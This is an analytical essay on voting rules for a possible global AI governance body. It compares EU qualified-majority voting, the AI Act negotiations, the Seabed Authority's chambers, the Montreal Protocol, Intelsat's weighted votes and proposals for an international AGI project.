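By the Penrose-Banzhaf index, Germany, France, Italy and the seven smallest states, from Lithuania down to Malta, have more power than the square-root rule would give them. The 15 states from Poland to Ireland have less, and Spain and Croatia have about the same. The Netherlands loses the most, with 3.8% of the power instead of the 4.6% it would have under the square-root rule. If Penrose's assumptions about voters hold, a citizen of Malta has more than two and a half times as much influence as a Dutch citizen.

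This pattern follows from counting both states and population. The published figures fit a straight line quite closely, with each state having about 1.7% of the power for being a state, plus a little over half a percentage point for every 1% of the population it contains. A square-root curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, so it lies above that line in the middle and below it at both ends.

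*From a toy model to the double square root voting system* points out that Penrose had found this drawback in double majorities some fifty years before the EU chose one. Spain, one of the losers in the 2006 figures from Słomczyński and Życzkowski, has gained power since Brexit. According to one study that Ehin cites, about 90% of the United Kingdom's power went to Germany, France, Spain, Poland and Italy.

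On the Shapley-Shubik index, the smallest states gain almost nothing and Germany has nearly as much power as its share of the population. The two indices differ most when states vote together. If France and Germany always agreed, they would have 18% of the power by the Penrose-Banzhaf index and 41% by the Shapley-Shubik index. If Poland, Hungary, Czechia and Slovakia did the same, they would rank above Germany on one index and below it on the other. A double majority can also produce such a reversal in Napel's artificial example, but this one involves a real institution and an existing alliance.

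The four-state condition barely affects these numbers. With 2026 populations, only 20 of some 134 million possible coalitions are groups of three states with more than 35% of the EU's people. *Double Majority and Generalized Brexit* (2018) finds that dropping the condition would make the biggest difference to Malta, the smallest state. But an index that treats all coalitions as equally likely is a poor way to judge a rule about large neighbours joining forces to block proposals. Thirteen of those 20 groups consist of France, Germany and one other state, and France and Germany work together more than almost any other pair of governments.

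Adjusting the thresholds might bring voting power closer to the square-root rule. *Invariably Suboptimal* (2008) explored this for the Nice and Lisbon rules and describes both as deviating strongly from Penrose's distribution. Kovács and colleagues cite later work showing that voting power responds sharply to changes in the two thresholds.

### What happens when members join

Nine countries could join the EU in the coming years. Ehin worked out which groups of member states could then pass or block a decision under the current voting rules, using three scenarios. The first adds Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia. The second adds six Western Balkan countries: Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia. The third adds all nine.

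| | 27 members | 30, with Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia | 33, with the Western Balkans | 36, with all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States needed to pass a proposal | 15 | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Members with under 10 million people | 15 | 17 | 21 | 23 |
| Their share of the population | 13.7% | 13.7% | 16.9% | 16.6% |
| Population share of the six founding members | 53.9% | 48.8% | 51.9% | 47.1% |
| Post-communist members | 11 | 14 | 17 | 20 |
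| Could post-communist members block together? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In an EU of 36 members, the post-communist states would meet the required number of states by themselves, but with only 32.1% of the population they would need at least three large partners to pass anything. Germany, France and Italy would drop from 47.1% of the population to 41.2%. They could still block a proposal with one partner of any size, but they would need 17 partners to pass one, up from 12 today. Ehin stresses that she counts formal weights and does not predict who would vote with whom. Her groups are best read as possible coalitions, particularly as the post-communist states disagree about Russia.

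Kovács and colleagues find that if the six Western Balkan countries joined, the smallest existing members would gain power on the Penrose-Banzhaf index, although each would be a smaller part of the EU. The six countries would add only 3.9% to the EU's population but raise the number of states needed from 15 to 19, so the state count would matter more. If all nine countries joined, every existing member would lose power, and Ukraine would enter as the fifth most powerful state with 5.4%, just ahead of Poland.

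Admitting many small states thus shifts power towards small states even if the rule stays the same. The founders of a global AI body would need to run this calculation for the membership they expect later as well as for their initial membership. Correcting the rule afterwards can be very hard. Ehin thinks a serious reform of the EU's voting rules, which every member would have to accept, is unlikely unless the large states offer the small ones something in return.

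### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others according to their risk. In late 2023, one of the main disputes over the act concerned foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Silicon UK's *EU Countries Endorse AI Act, Due Next Month* reports that France, Germany and Italy wanted their developers to regulate themselves so that EU firms would not fall behind. The European Parliament, which also has to approve most EU laws, considered the technology too important to be left to self-regulation.

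The three governments represented about 47% of the EU's population, more than the 35% needed to block, but they were one state short of a blocking minority. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after more than 36 hours of talks. In January 2024 the Free Democrats, a party in Germany's governing coalition, dropped their objections about red tape, and Germany said it would approve the law. That largely ended the danger of a block, because France and Italy had 28% between them and would have needed at least two more states that together had about 7% of the population.

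Ministers adopted the Act on 21 May 2024. Thierry Breton, then the single market commissioner, announced that all 27 states had backed it, according to Brussels Signal's *European Council unanimously approves Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

It is hard to say how much the possibility of a block changed the text. The three governments lost on the main point, since the Act puts binding duties on companies that make general-purpose models. It does allow those companies to use codes of practice to show that they comply, which is nearer to what the three had asked for. The threat of a block cannot fully explain this apparent concession, because Parliament, the Commission and the other 24 governments were bargaining over the same clauses. The Council publishes votes only when it adopts a law, and before that stage ambassadors only indicate how their ministers intend to vote. We therefore cannot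 tell from the unanimous result in May who was ready to block in December.

### The AI omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a law, known as the AI omnibus, to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it. The Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives its legal basis as Article 114, the treaty article that lets the EU harmonise single-market rules, so a qualified majority in the Council would be enough.

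The governments disagreed early on about who should make sure that people who work with AI understand it. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* reports that Austria, Poland and Bulgaria were among those that wanted to move at least part of this duty from companies to governments and the Commission. Malta, Belgium, Spain and France were among those that wanted companies to keep it. On the 2026 figures, the last four have 28.8% of the population, too little to block the law without more allies but more than enough to demand further talks.

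In March 2026 the ambassadors agreed on a common position. MLex's *Common position on AI Act changes endorsed by EU countries* (2026) reports that it included a ban on sexual deepfakes, with a late exception, not yet written into the text, for police who infiltrate paedophile networks. Of the Council's decisions on AI, this ban is the closest to a clause in an alignment target, because it settles what AI systems must not produce and for whom they may make an exception.

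A harder fight followed over industrial AI, meaning AI built into machinery and other products. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, had promised companies at the Hannover trade fair that he would free it from restrictive rules. But Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported on 23 April that the member states had refused to weaken the rules. This put them at odds with Parliament. Germany has 18.5% of the EU's population and needs at least three other states to block a proposal.

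The final text still moved in the direction Merz wanted. According to InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026), AI in machinery only has to meet the safety rules for machinery, provided that these protect people equally well. This is the best-documented change to the text, and it probably owes more to the negotiations with Parliament, whose consent the law also needed, than to any blocking minority in the Council. Parliament approved the deal in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

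Ministers adopted the omnibus in Luxembourg on 29 June, and it has been in force since July. It also postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems inside products, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans AI-generated sexual deepfakes as high-risk rules face delays*. The vote took place at a meeting of employment, health and consumer ministers, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). This is normal in the Council, where ministers often approve without debate what ambassadors have already agreed.

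A decision of October 2026 was more controversial. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the member states had agreed a position on a separate data law that would let companies use personal data to train AI. noyb's *AI* (2026), a post by the Austrian privacy campaign group, calls this a "digital expropriation" and says that Germany and other large states supported it. The group is a party to the dispute, and Parliament has yet to agree to the text. If it became law, the governments voting yes would represent at least 65% of the EU's population, whatever those people thought about companies training AI on their personal data.

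### The same rule for 193 states

If a global AI body had the UN's members and copied the EU's percentages, the thresholds would be as follows. The population shares use UN projections for 2025.

| | EU | Global AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 27 | 193 |
| States needed to pass (55%) | 15 | 107 |
| States needed to block, whatever their size | 13 | 87 |
| Population of the smallest states that could block | 9.6% | about 2.4% |
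| States needed if the 72% rule applied | 20 | 139 |
| Share of the two largest members | 33.7% (Germany and France) | 35.2% (India and China) |

India, with 17.9% of the world's population, would be in much the same position as Germany, which has 18.5% of the EU's. If India voted no, a proposal would need the support of states with about 79% of the remaining population. But three EU members besides Germany have more than 10% of its population, while China is the only country besides India with more than 10% of the world's.

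India and China together would exceed the 35% needed to block by around 15 million people. Since the rest of the world is growing faster, that margin would probably disappear within a couple of years. For now, the other 191 members together would have 64.8% of the population, slightly too little to pass a decision.

The four-state condition is supposed to prevent a veto of this kind. If India and China were the only members opposed, the proposal would pass by 191 votes to two. It would pass even if the United States also opposed it, although the three have about 39% of the world's population and two of them are home to most of the leading AI companies. They could block it if a fourth state joined them, even one as small as Tuvalu.

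In practice the condition would hardly ever help, because abstentions count as votes against. When a General Assembly committee voted on Russia's AI draft, more than 40 states abstained. In a body of 193 members, at least two governments will nearly always abstain for reasons of their own, and India and China would then have their blocking minority without persuading anyone.

Designers could scale the condition in other ways. For votes in which only some EU states take part, the treaty sets the minimum blocking group at the smallest number of states that can exceed 35% of the population, plus one. That formula also gives four for the whole EU, but it gives three for the world. Keeping the EU's proportion of four states out of 27 would instead require a blocking group of 29 members, so India and China would have to find 27 others. This version would actually restrain them, but it would also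 prevent a smaller group of populous countries from blocking a clause they all opposed, which might be much harder to justify when the subject is religion or family law.

Other groups would find it difficult to block on population. India without China would need at least six other countries, as would China without India, and a group with neither would need at least 19 members. The United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and all the EU countries have about 13% of the population and 31 states, so they could not block an alignment target by population or by number of states. Even with India, they would have only about 30% of the population.

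The Group of 77, a UN coalition of developing countries that now has some 130 members, including India and China, contains about four-fifths of the world's people. It could adopt an alignment target without any votes from rich countries, but under the 72% rule it would fall a few states short.

Russia's AI draft, by contrast, would have failed on the state count, since its 79 votes were 28 short of the 107 needed.

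The rule protects against decisions by a small part of humanity much better than equal votes or square-root weights do. At least 65% of the world's people would live in the states voting yes, or about 61% if only India, China and the United States objected. But the EU rule works alongside a Commission that drafts the proposals and a Parliament that can reject them, and a global AI body might have neither. The United States would have one vote among 193 and 4.2% of the population count instead of the veto it has at the IMF, so it would have little reason to accept the rule without some other protection.

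## Requiring separate majorities from groups of states

Under the EU's double majority, a global AI body could adopt an alignment target against the votes of every state that hosts a leading AI company. Some treaties guard against this kind of result by dividing members into groups and requiring each group's consent. International commodity organisations often count the votes of exporting and importing countries separately, according to Forethought.

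### The chambers of the International Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction. Its more than 170 member states elect a Council of 36 members. The United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* reserves Council seats for states with particular interests in mining and creates four voting groups called chambers.

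| Seats | Who holds them | Chamber | No votes with which the chamber can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Large consumers or importers of the metals found on the seabed | Consumers | 3 |
| 4 | States that have invested most in seabed mining, directly or through their companies | Investors | 3 |
| 4 | Major exporters of the same metals, including at least two developing countries | Exporters | 3 |
| 24 | Six developing countries with special interests, such as large populations or no coastline, and 18 states chosen for regional balance | The developing countries among them | About 11 |

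Each Council member has one vote. The Council must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a substantive decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and a majority in any chamber can block it. If all 36 members vote, 24 votes meet the threshold, but three exporters could defeat a proposal that the other 33 members support.

The chamber adds little for developing countries. Any 13 members can already prevent a two-thirds majority, and the US government estimated in 1994 that the chamber lowers that number to about 11. A rich country that holds a seat only for regional balance belongs to no chamber. *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex* (Wolfrum 1995) notes that such a country can block a decision only with 12 other members.

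Forethought summarises the rule as requiring all four groups to vote in favour, but the agreement only requires that no chamber has a majority against. A two-two split in a chamber of four therefore doesn't block a proposal. The wording doesn't settle whether "a majority" means most of the chamber or most of those who vote, so two votes against, one in favour and one abstention could lead to a legal dispute.

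The agreement reverses this rule for applications to explore or mine. A commission of experts, now 41 of them, can recommend an application by a simple majority. The Council then has to approve it unless two-thirds of the members voting, including a majority in every chamber, reject it. If the Council does nothing for 60 days, the application normally counts as approved. Wolfrum points out that two consumers or two investors are enough to prevent the rejection of a recommended application. In principle, it could be approved even if the other 34 Council members all voted to reject it.

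According to UNCLOS Debate, the idea of chambers goes back to a 1970 proposal by the Nixon administration that aimed to protect minorities while keeping one vote per state. The 1994 agreement also reserves a seat among the consumers for the state that had the largest economy when the underlying convention took effect that year. That state is the United States, which has never joined.

Forethought tentatively blames the lack of weighted voting. That may be part of the explanation, since a member of a four-seat chamber needs two allies to block a decision. But the American government had proposed the chambers, and the president sent the agreement to the Senate in 1994, so the voting rule was probably not the main obstacle.

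### The dispute over mining rules

The chambers have no role in the Authority's longest dispute, over the rules for commercial mining. Under Article 161 of the convention, reproduced in the United Nations' *Part XI. Section 4. The Authority*, the Council can adopt or amend mining rules only by consensus. It also needs consensus to protect developing countries that mine the same metals on land, to recommend how to share the profits and to amend the seabed regime. A single formal objection blocks a decision, as at the World Trade Organization. If a state is going to object, the Council's president must set up a conciliation committee of up to nine members, which has 14 days to look for a compromise.

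Under this rule, the Council still adopted rules for exploration in 2000, 2010 and 2012, but it has found it much harder to agree on rules for commercial mining. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) reports that 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a precautionary pause by that month, while other members complained about delay. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the Council again failed to finish the rules in July.

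The drafters of the 1994 agreement expected some states to stall. If a state whose company wants to mine asks for the rules, the Council has two years to complete them. If it misses that deadline, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" a pending application. Wolfrum concluded from this clause that nobody could use the consensus requirement to block mining indefinitely.

The Pacific island state of Nauru made such a request in 2021. TRT World's *UN to accept applications from firms that want to mine ocean's floor* reports that the Council agreed companies could apply from 9 July, when the two years ran out, but planned further talks on whether it could delay approving applications. More than three years later, the Authority has not approved a commercial mine.

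The Metals Company, the Canadian firm with the strongest interest, has a subsidiary that explores the seabed under a contract sponsored by Nauru, but in March 2025 it announced that it would apply for a permit under American law. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes how the United States is creating its own permits for the international seabed. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, called unilateral mining a violation of international law. She also brought forward her target for finishing the rules to the end of 2026, partly in response to the American push, according to Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law*.

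The dispute is evidence about consensus and deadlines, but not much about chambers. Two years' notice and the threat of automatic approval did not get 36 governments to agree on a text, and the delay encouraged a company to turn to a government outside the system. A global AI body that needed consensus to adopt its first alignment target would run the same risk, particularly if the United States were not a member.

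It is unclear whether the Council has ever counted votes by chamber. In July 2026 it extended the exploration contract of The Metals Company's subsidiary. PINA, a Pacific news service, wrote that the Council "voted" to do so, but journalists often use that word for decisions made by consensus. The Authority does count votes in elections, and Newsday reported that Carvalho won hers in 2024 by 79 to 34. But that vote was in the full Assembly, which has no chambers and gives each member one vote.

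### Developing and developed countries in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, uses only two groups. Changing the timetable for cutting a chemical originally required the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, and those in favour had to account for at least half of all parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. This rule resembled a vote weighted by computing capacity. In 1990 governments kept the two-thirds requirement but replaced the consumption test in Article 2 with separate majorities of developing and developed countries.

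These votes can bind a country that voted against the change. A change to the timetable, which the treaty calls an adjustment, applies to every party without new ratification. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. A global AI body could similarly tighten existing clauses of its AI constitution by vote but require ratification to extend the constitution to a new subject.

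The Protocol now has 198 parties, and roughly 150 of them count as developing countries. They could reach the two-thirds threshold of 132 votes on their own, but they would still need a majority of the 50 or so developed countries. Requiring a separate majority of developing countries no longer makes a difference if everyone votes, because half of them make up more than a third of all parties, enough to block a two-thirds majority. That requirement mattered more in 1990, when many developing countries, including China and India, had not yet joined.

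The same rule governs the Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which pays for developing countries to replace the chemicals. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on its Executive Committee. In a vote, a proposal needs a two-thirds majority, or ten of the 14 votes, with at least four from each side. Neither the donors nor the recipients can spend the money without the other side's agreement.

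### Counting contributors instead of naming them

The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which funds environmental projects in developing countries, protects donors without defining which countries count as donors. Paragraph 26 of its founding document, reproduced in the GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023), requires its 32-member Council to decide by consensus. If consensus proves impossible, any Council member can demand a formal vote. A proposal then needs the support of 60% of all participating countries, and its supporters must have provided 60% of all contributions. Most Council members represent several countries and, unlike the IMF's directors, may cast each country's vote separately.

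The facility has about 186 participants, so around 75 of them could block a proposal, as could donors responsible for just over 40% of contributions. Contributions are counted cumulatively from the facility's pilot phase in the early 1990s, so a donor that stops paying keeps credit for past payments, and a new donor gains influence slowly.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the Multilateral Fund's committee and the GEF Council appear to have decided everything by consensus so far. Their formal voting rules may still affect what members will accept, but no voting results show who would win a contested vote.

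### Group majorities and weighted totals

In a weighted total, a group of states' protection depends on how many votes it has. The 77 IMF members with the fewest votes have less than 4% between them, so they could never block a loan. If a treaty required a separate majority of these states, any 39 of them could block any decision, regardless of their share of the total vote.

A group with equal weight can still be outvoted. Wolfrum describes how the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN lending agency, divided its 1,800 votes equally among industrialised countries, oil exporters and other developing countries. With 600 votes each, any two groups voting together could outvote the third under any threshold up to two-thirds. Under the Seabed Authority's rule, the third group could have blocked them.

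Group majorities also differ from a single-country veto like the American one at the IMF. A government in a group of four can't block a decision alone, which makes it harder for one state to hold up everyone else for reasons of its own. But a handful of states can still withhold their consent to gain something else, even if they care little about the subject of the vote. Three chip-exporting countries might agree to a clause on political speech only in return for concessions on trade.

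### Groups for a global AI body

The most obvious groups would be the states where companies train the most advanced AI systems, the states that supply the chips, and everyone else. Suppose a body with 40 members follows the Seabed Authority's rule and votes on a clause requiring AI systems to tell users when a government has ordered the company to restrict an answer.

| Group | Members | Yes | No |
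|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Chip suppliers | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| All others | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| **Total** | **40** | **31** | **9** |

The clause has 77.5% of the votes, well above two-thirds, but it fails because most of the frontier developers oppose it. Without the group rule, blocking it would have taken 14 no votes, five more than it received.

If one of the three opponents abstained, the frontier developers would split two to two. The clause would pass under the Seabed Authority's rule, since no group would have a majority against it. It would fail under the Montreal Protocol's rule, which requires a majority in favour in each group.

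Under the rule for mining applications, if the body's testers recommended releasing a model and the same 31 governments voted to stop it, the release would go ahead, because stopping it would need a majority of the five frontier developers and only two agree. The choice between the two versions of the rule would therefore determine whether three governments could prevent a release or force one through.

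The Penrose-Banzhaf index understates these effects, because states in the same group tend to share an interest and vote together. It gives a frontier developer only about 1.4 times the power of a state in the largest group.

### Deciding who belongs to which group

At the Seabed Authority, the Assembly lists the countries that meet each group's criteria before it elects the Council, and each group nominates its own candidates. A state that qualifies for several groups can represent only one. The criteria are less precise than they sound. Wolfrum notes that the agreement does not specify whether a consumer country needs 2% of the world market in any one metal or on average across all of them, and that it never defines a "major" exporter. The secretariat of the Council of the European Community had considerable difficulty when it drafted a list in 1994.

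Grouping states would be harder for AI. A threshold for training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, could define frontier developers, but it would need regular updating as companies build larger systems. The body would also have to decide whether Google DeepMind, which is based in London but American-owned, makes the United Kingdom a frontier developer. The United States could qualify as both a developer and a chip supplier, and would presumably choose the group where it had more allies. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but is not a UN member, so a body that followed UN membership would leave it out of the suppliers' group.

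The size of the group matters as much as the criteria. If only the United States and China counted as frontier developers, neither could block alone under the Seabed Authority's rule, because one vote against out of two is not a majority. Under the Montreal Protocol's rule, either could block alone, because a majority of two requires both votes.

A treaty could avoid these arguments by fixing the list in advance. One proposal for an international AGI project would similarly require the consent of its founding members for some decisions. However, a fixed list would keep out states that became important later, while an open one would encourage governments to build frontier models to gain a say.

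Groups based on AI production also fit some decisions better than others. Developers and chip suppliers have a direct stake in rules on testing or releases, and the body would need their cooperation to enforce those rules. They have a weaker claim to a separate say on what an AI system should tell people about religion. Regional groups, like the five the Seabed Authority uses to balance its Council, might suit that question better, but countries in the same region often disagree about religion.

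## Weighting votes by equity: Intelsat and proposals for an international AGI project

A global AI body would find it hard to enforce an alignment target without the United States, which hosts most of the leading AI companies. Some researchers would therefore give the United States more than half of the votes but restrict how it can use them on the most important questions. In these proposals, votes depend on equity, which is each member's ownership share in a jointly funded project. The IMF also ties votes to money, but equity would give members a share of the profits as well.

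The proposed model for an international AGI project is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite system in the 1960s. The United States had the technology to build the system alone. It chose a shared project mainly to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar.

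### Intelsat's first rules

Intelsat's founders signed an interim treaty in 1964. The treaty, published by the UK Foreign Office as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave each signatory one vote for each percentage point of the costs it agreed to pay. Negotiators based the percentages on estimates of international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of traffic with places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico.

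The United States had 61 of the 100 votes, the United Kingdom had 8.4, and France and West Germany had 6.1 each. None of the other 15 signatories had more than 3.75. The Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company that Congress had created, cast the American votes. COMSAT also managed the system, so the largest voter prepared the budgets and recommended the satellites that the others voted on.

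Most decisions needed a majority of the votes cast, which the United States could supply alone. For 14 kinds of decision, including the choice of satellite system, budgets, large contracts and charges, the yes votes had to exceed the largest member's total by at least 12.5. The United States had 61 votes, so these decisions needed at least 73.5. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 for some of these decisions.

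| Signatories in favour | Votes | At first (73.5 needed) | After 60 days (69.5 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom and France | 75.5 | Passes | Passes |
| United States, United Kingdom and Canada | 73.15 | Fails | Passes |
| United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | Fails | Passes |
| United States and France | 67.1 | Fails | Fails |
| Everyone except the United States | 39 | Fails | Fails |

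As the third row shows, the figure of 8.5 is exactly the combined vote of Canada, Australia and Japan, which the United States had insisted on including as a counterweight to the Europeans. If the European signatories voted together, their 30.5 votes were enough to block a decision for the first 60 days. After that, they also needed Canada, Australia or Japan to join them. In the EU Council, by contrast, a delay gives opponents time to negotiate but doesn't reduce the number of votes needed.

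The smaller margin applied only to choosing satellites for global coverage and to the budgets, contracts and launches needed to get the system working. It did not apply to charges or to recommending amendments. An AI body could similarly use a smaller margin for releasing models, where delay is harmful, and keep the full margin for changes to the alignment target.

Each new member's share reduced the existing members' shares proportionally, but new members could hold no more than 17% in total. The American share could therefore never fall below 83% of its initial 61%, or about 50.6%. Forethought gives the starting share as 60.1%, but that would have allowed it to fall just below half, so the treaty's 61% is almost certainly right. The required margin stayed at 12.5 votes, so as the other members' total rose from 39 towards 49.4, the United States would have needed about a quarter of their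 votes instead of a third.

### The permanent rules of 1973

The Europeans accepted these terms because they could not yet build a rival system, and because the treaty promised negotiations on a permanent agreement. All sides expected the American lead in technology to shrink. The United States was willing to give up influence later in return for control over early decisions, above all the choice of satellite. The negotiations began in 1969, and the new rules took effect in 1973.

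Under the new rules, votes on the Board of Governors followed each member's use of the satellites. According to JAXA's *Article IX*, a copy of the voting article published by Japan's space agency, no governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other governors shared any excess equally. If the governors could not agree unanimously, they could pass a decision of substance in either of two ways:

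- at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes supported it, or
- all but three governors supported it, whatever their votes.

With 40% of the votes, the United States could always prevent a two-thirds majority. But on a board of 20, 17 governors could pass a decision without that majority, so the United States needed three allies to block one. The EU Council's rule that a blocking minority must include at least four states works in much the same way.

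Intelsat also had an Assembly of Parties, in which each country had one vote. Its substantive decisions need two-thirds of the members present and voting, according to the *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2026) from ITSO, the intergovernmental organisation that remained after Intelsat's privatisation in 2001. In 2007 ITSO's members used this rule to amend the treaty and protect the orbital positions they hold in common.

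The 1964 rules did what the Americans wanted. The system reached global coverage in 1969, and a rival Soviet network stayed small. But Intelsat's members were voting on engineering and prices, and the countries that used the satellites most also paid most of the costs, so votes weighted by use fairly reflected each country's stake in the result. An alignment target would affect everyone who uses the AI systems, including people in countries that own none of the project.

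### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, applied this model in January 2026 to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. His plan appears in a Forethought research note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. He describes the note as work in progress and does not currently plan to continue this line of research. He expects many of the details to be wrong and offers them so that others can criticise something concrete.

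Nine governments would found the project. Five are the Five Eyes intelligence partners: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to chipmaking. Members would agree not to train frontier models for AI research outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to build AGI.

| Holder | Share of equity | Does it carry votes? |
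|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| For sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% | Only if a country buys it |

Countries in good standing are those that stop training frontier models, whether or not they join. They would share 10% of the equity, with half divided equally and half by population. If all 193 UN members qualified, India would receive about 0.9% of the equity and Tuvalu about 0.03%. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the project's board, so India would have to buy more equity to get one.

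Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as the fundamental parts of the alignment target, the release of a model's weights and decisions to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. (A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained system, and anyone who has them can run it.)

### What the percentages allow

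With 52% of the equity, the United States would settle ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions require two-thirds, so the United States could veto them but would need 14.7 points from other members to pass one. The nine founders together have 67%, a third of a percentage point more than the threshold. If all of the equity carried votes, they could pass a major decision without anyone else, but only if practically all of them agreed. The remaining holders have 33%, a third of a point too little to block one.

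Some of the equity would carry no votes, because companies can buy equity but cannot vote. The 10% for countries in good standing may not carry votes either. The draft treaty in the note's appendix ties votes to equity, but it lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and many of these countries would not be members. If two-thirds means two-thirds of the equity that carries votes, the amount needed depends on how much equity does.

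| Equity that carries votes | Total points | US share of votes | Points the US needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67 | 78% | None |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Founders and countries that have bought all 23 points | 90 | 58% | 8 |
| All equity | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |

The United States would have at least two-thirds of the votes by itself whenever the total was 78 points or less. This is likely at the start, when the members have to adopt the first alignment target, because the project would sell the 23% in stages.

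The only check on the United States would then be the required two-thirds majority of founders. That is six of the nine, so the United States would need five of the other eight, and any four could block it. For example, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands and New Zealand, which have about 1% of the world's population, could block an alignment target. The United States could adopt one with the five smallest founders, and together those six countries have about 6% of the world's population.

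If only the founders vote, the founders' count gives the United States a Penrose-Banzhaf index of 36% on major decisions and each other founder 14%. Without the count, the United States would have 100% and the others zero.

The draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions, with no minimum number of supporting members. This may be an oversight in an unfinished note, but a government that signed the current text could be agreeing to let the United States write the alignment target alone. For instance, the draft suggests that the AI constitution should prevent AI systems from being loyal to any single country. With two-thirds of the votes, the United States could remove that protection. It could also amend the treaty, because amendments count as major decisions.

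The same wording could be read in an almost opposite way, with the project's two-thirds as a share of all equity, including equity without votes. The IMF's higher thresholds are similarly shares of all the votes in the organisation. If only the founders could vote, a major decision would then need 66.7 of their 67 points, and any founder with more than a third of a point could block it. The choice between the two readings would matter more than a few points of equity.

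Restoring the founders' count or adopting Intelsat's formula would solve the problem. If major decisions required the largest member's votes plus a fixed margin, the United States could never pass one alone, however few other members had bought equity.

It is also unclear which decisions count as major. The note gives "fundamental aspects" of the alignment target as an example, and the draft treaty lists constraints on the AI constitution. A clause on how AI systems discuss a banned political party might be a fundamental aspect or a detail. The United States could write the clause alone if it were a detail, and could also classify it as a detail if a simple majority settled such disputes. Intelsat's permanent rules partly addressed this problem. The chairman decided whether a disputed question was procedural or substantive, and two-thirds of the governors voting could overrule him, with one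 vote each.

MacAskill also proposes checks that do not depend on votes. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, which would take two-thirds of the founders to unlock, and the founders' leaders would have access to kill switches in the data centres. These checks would help against an American takeover of the project. But they are a clumsy way to contest a single clause, since a founder that disliked the wording on political speech would have to threaten to shut down a data centre. The draft treaty does not mention these checks either.

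### The case for an American majority

The main reason for the 52% is feasibility. MacAskill argues that the United States already dominates AI and, without an international project, would probably dominate AGI development through its companies or its government. It gives up little by joining a project in which it still controls most decisions, and that control lets the project act quickly. In return, the other founders gain a say in the decisions that matter most. He particularly wants to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

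MacAskill calls the group of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but accepts it because it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. The founders have about 9% of the world's people. He leaves out China because he presumes the United States would refuse to include it, although China could buy equity later. To make that more likely, he also leaves out Taiwan as a founder.

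The feasibility argument is persuasive about why the United States might join, but less so about why it would accept the founders' count. Its allies had little to bargain with in 1964. Forethought argues that they have more now, because the United States depends on companies such as ASML in the Netherlands, whose machines are essential for producing advanced chips. That could win the allies better terms, or slow the negotiations, since each ally would have more reason to hold out. The American government also has less direct control over AI than it had over satellites, because private companies develop the leading models and own most of the chips.

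Moving from interim to permanent rules may be harder for an AGI project than it was for Intelsat. MacAskill's draft requires permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. In the 1960s the United States expected its lead to shrink, so it lost little by promising to renegotiate. A country that expected AGI to widen its lead would have much less reason to keep such a promise.

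### Shares that anyone can buy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's working paper *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) describes a model based on companies instead of governments. One or more corporations develop AGI, and people, funds and governments all over the world can buy their shares. Bostrom sees this as an improved version of the present situation, since investors can already buy shares in Alphabet and Meta.

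The version he describes in most detail has a single American company with several classes of shares. A Class A share might carry one vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A shares, but the company might restrict the other two classes to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and give Class C shares to founders and other key parties. Foreign countries, including rivals of the United States, could each buy shares up to a high limit, perhaps 20%.

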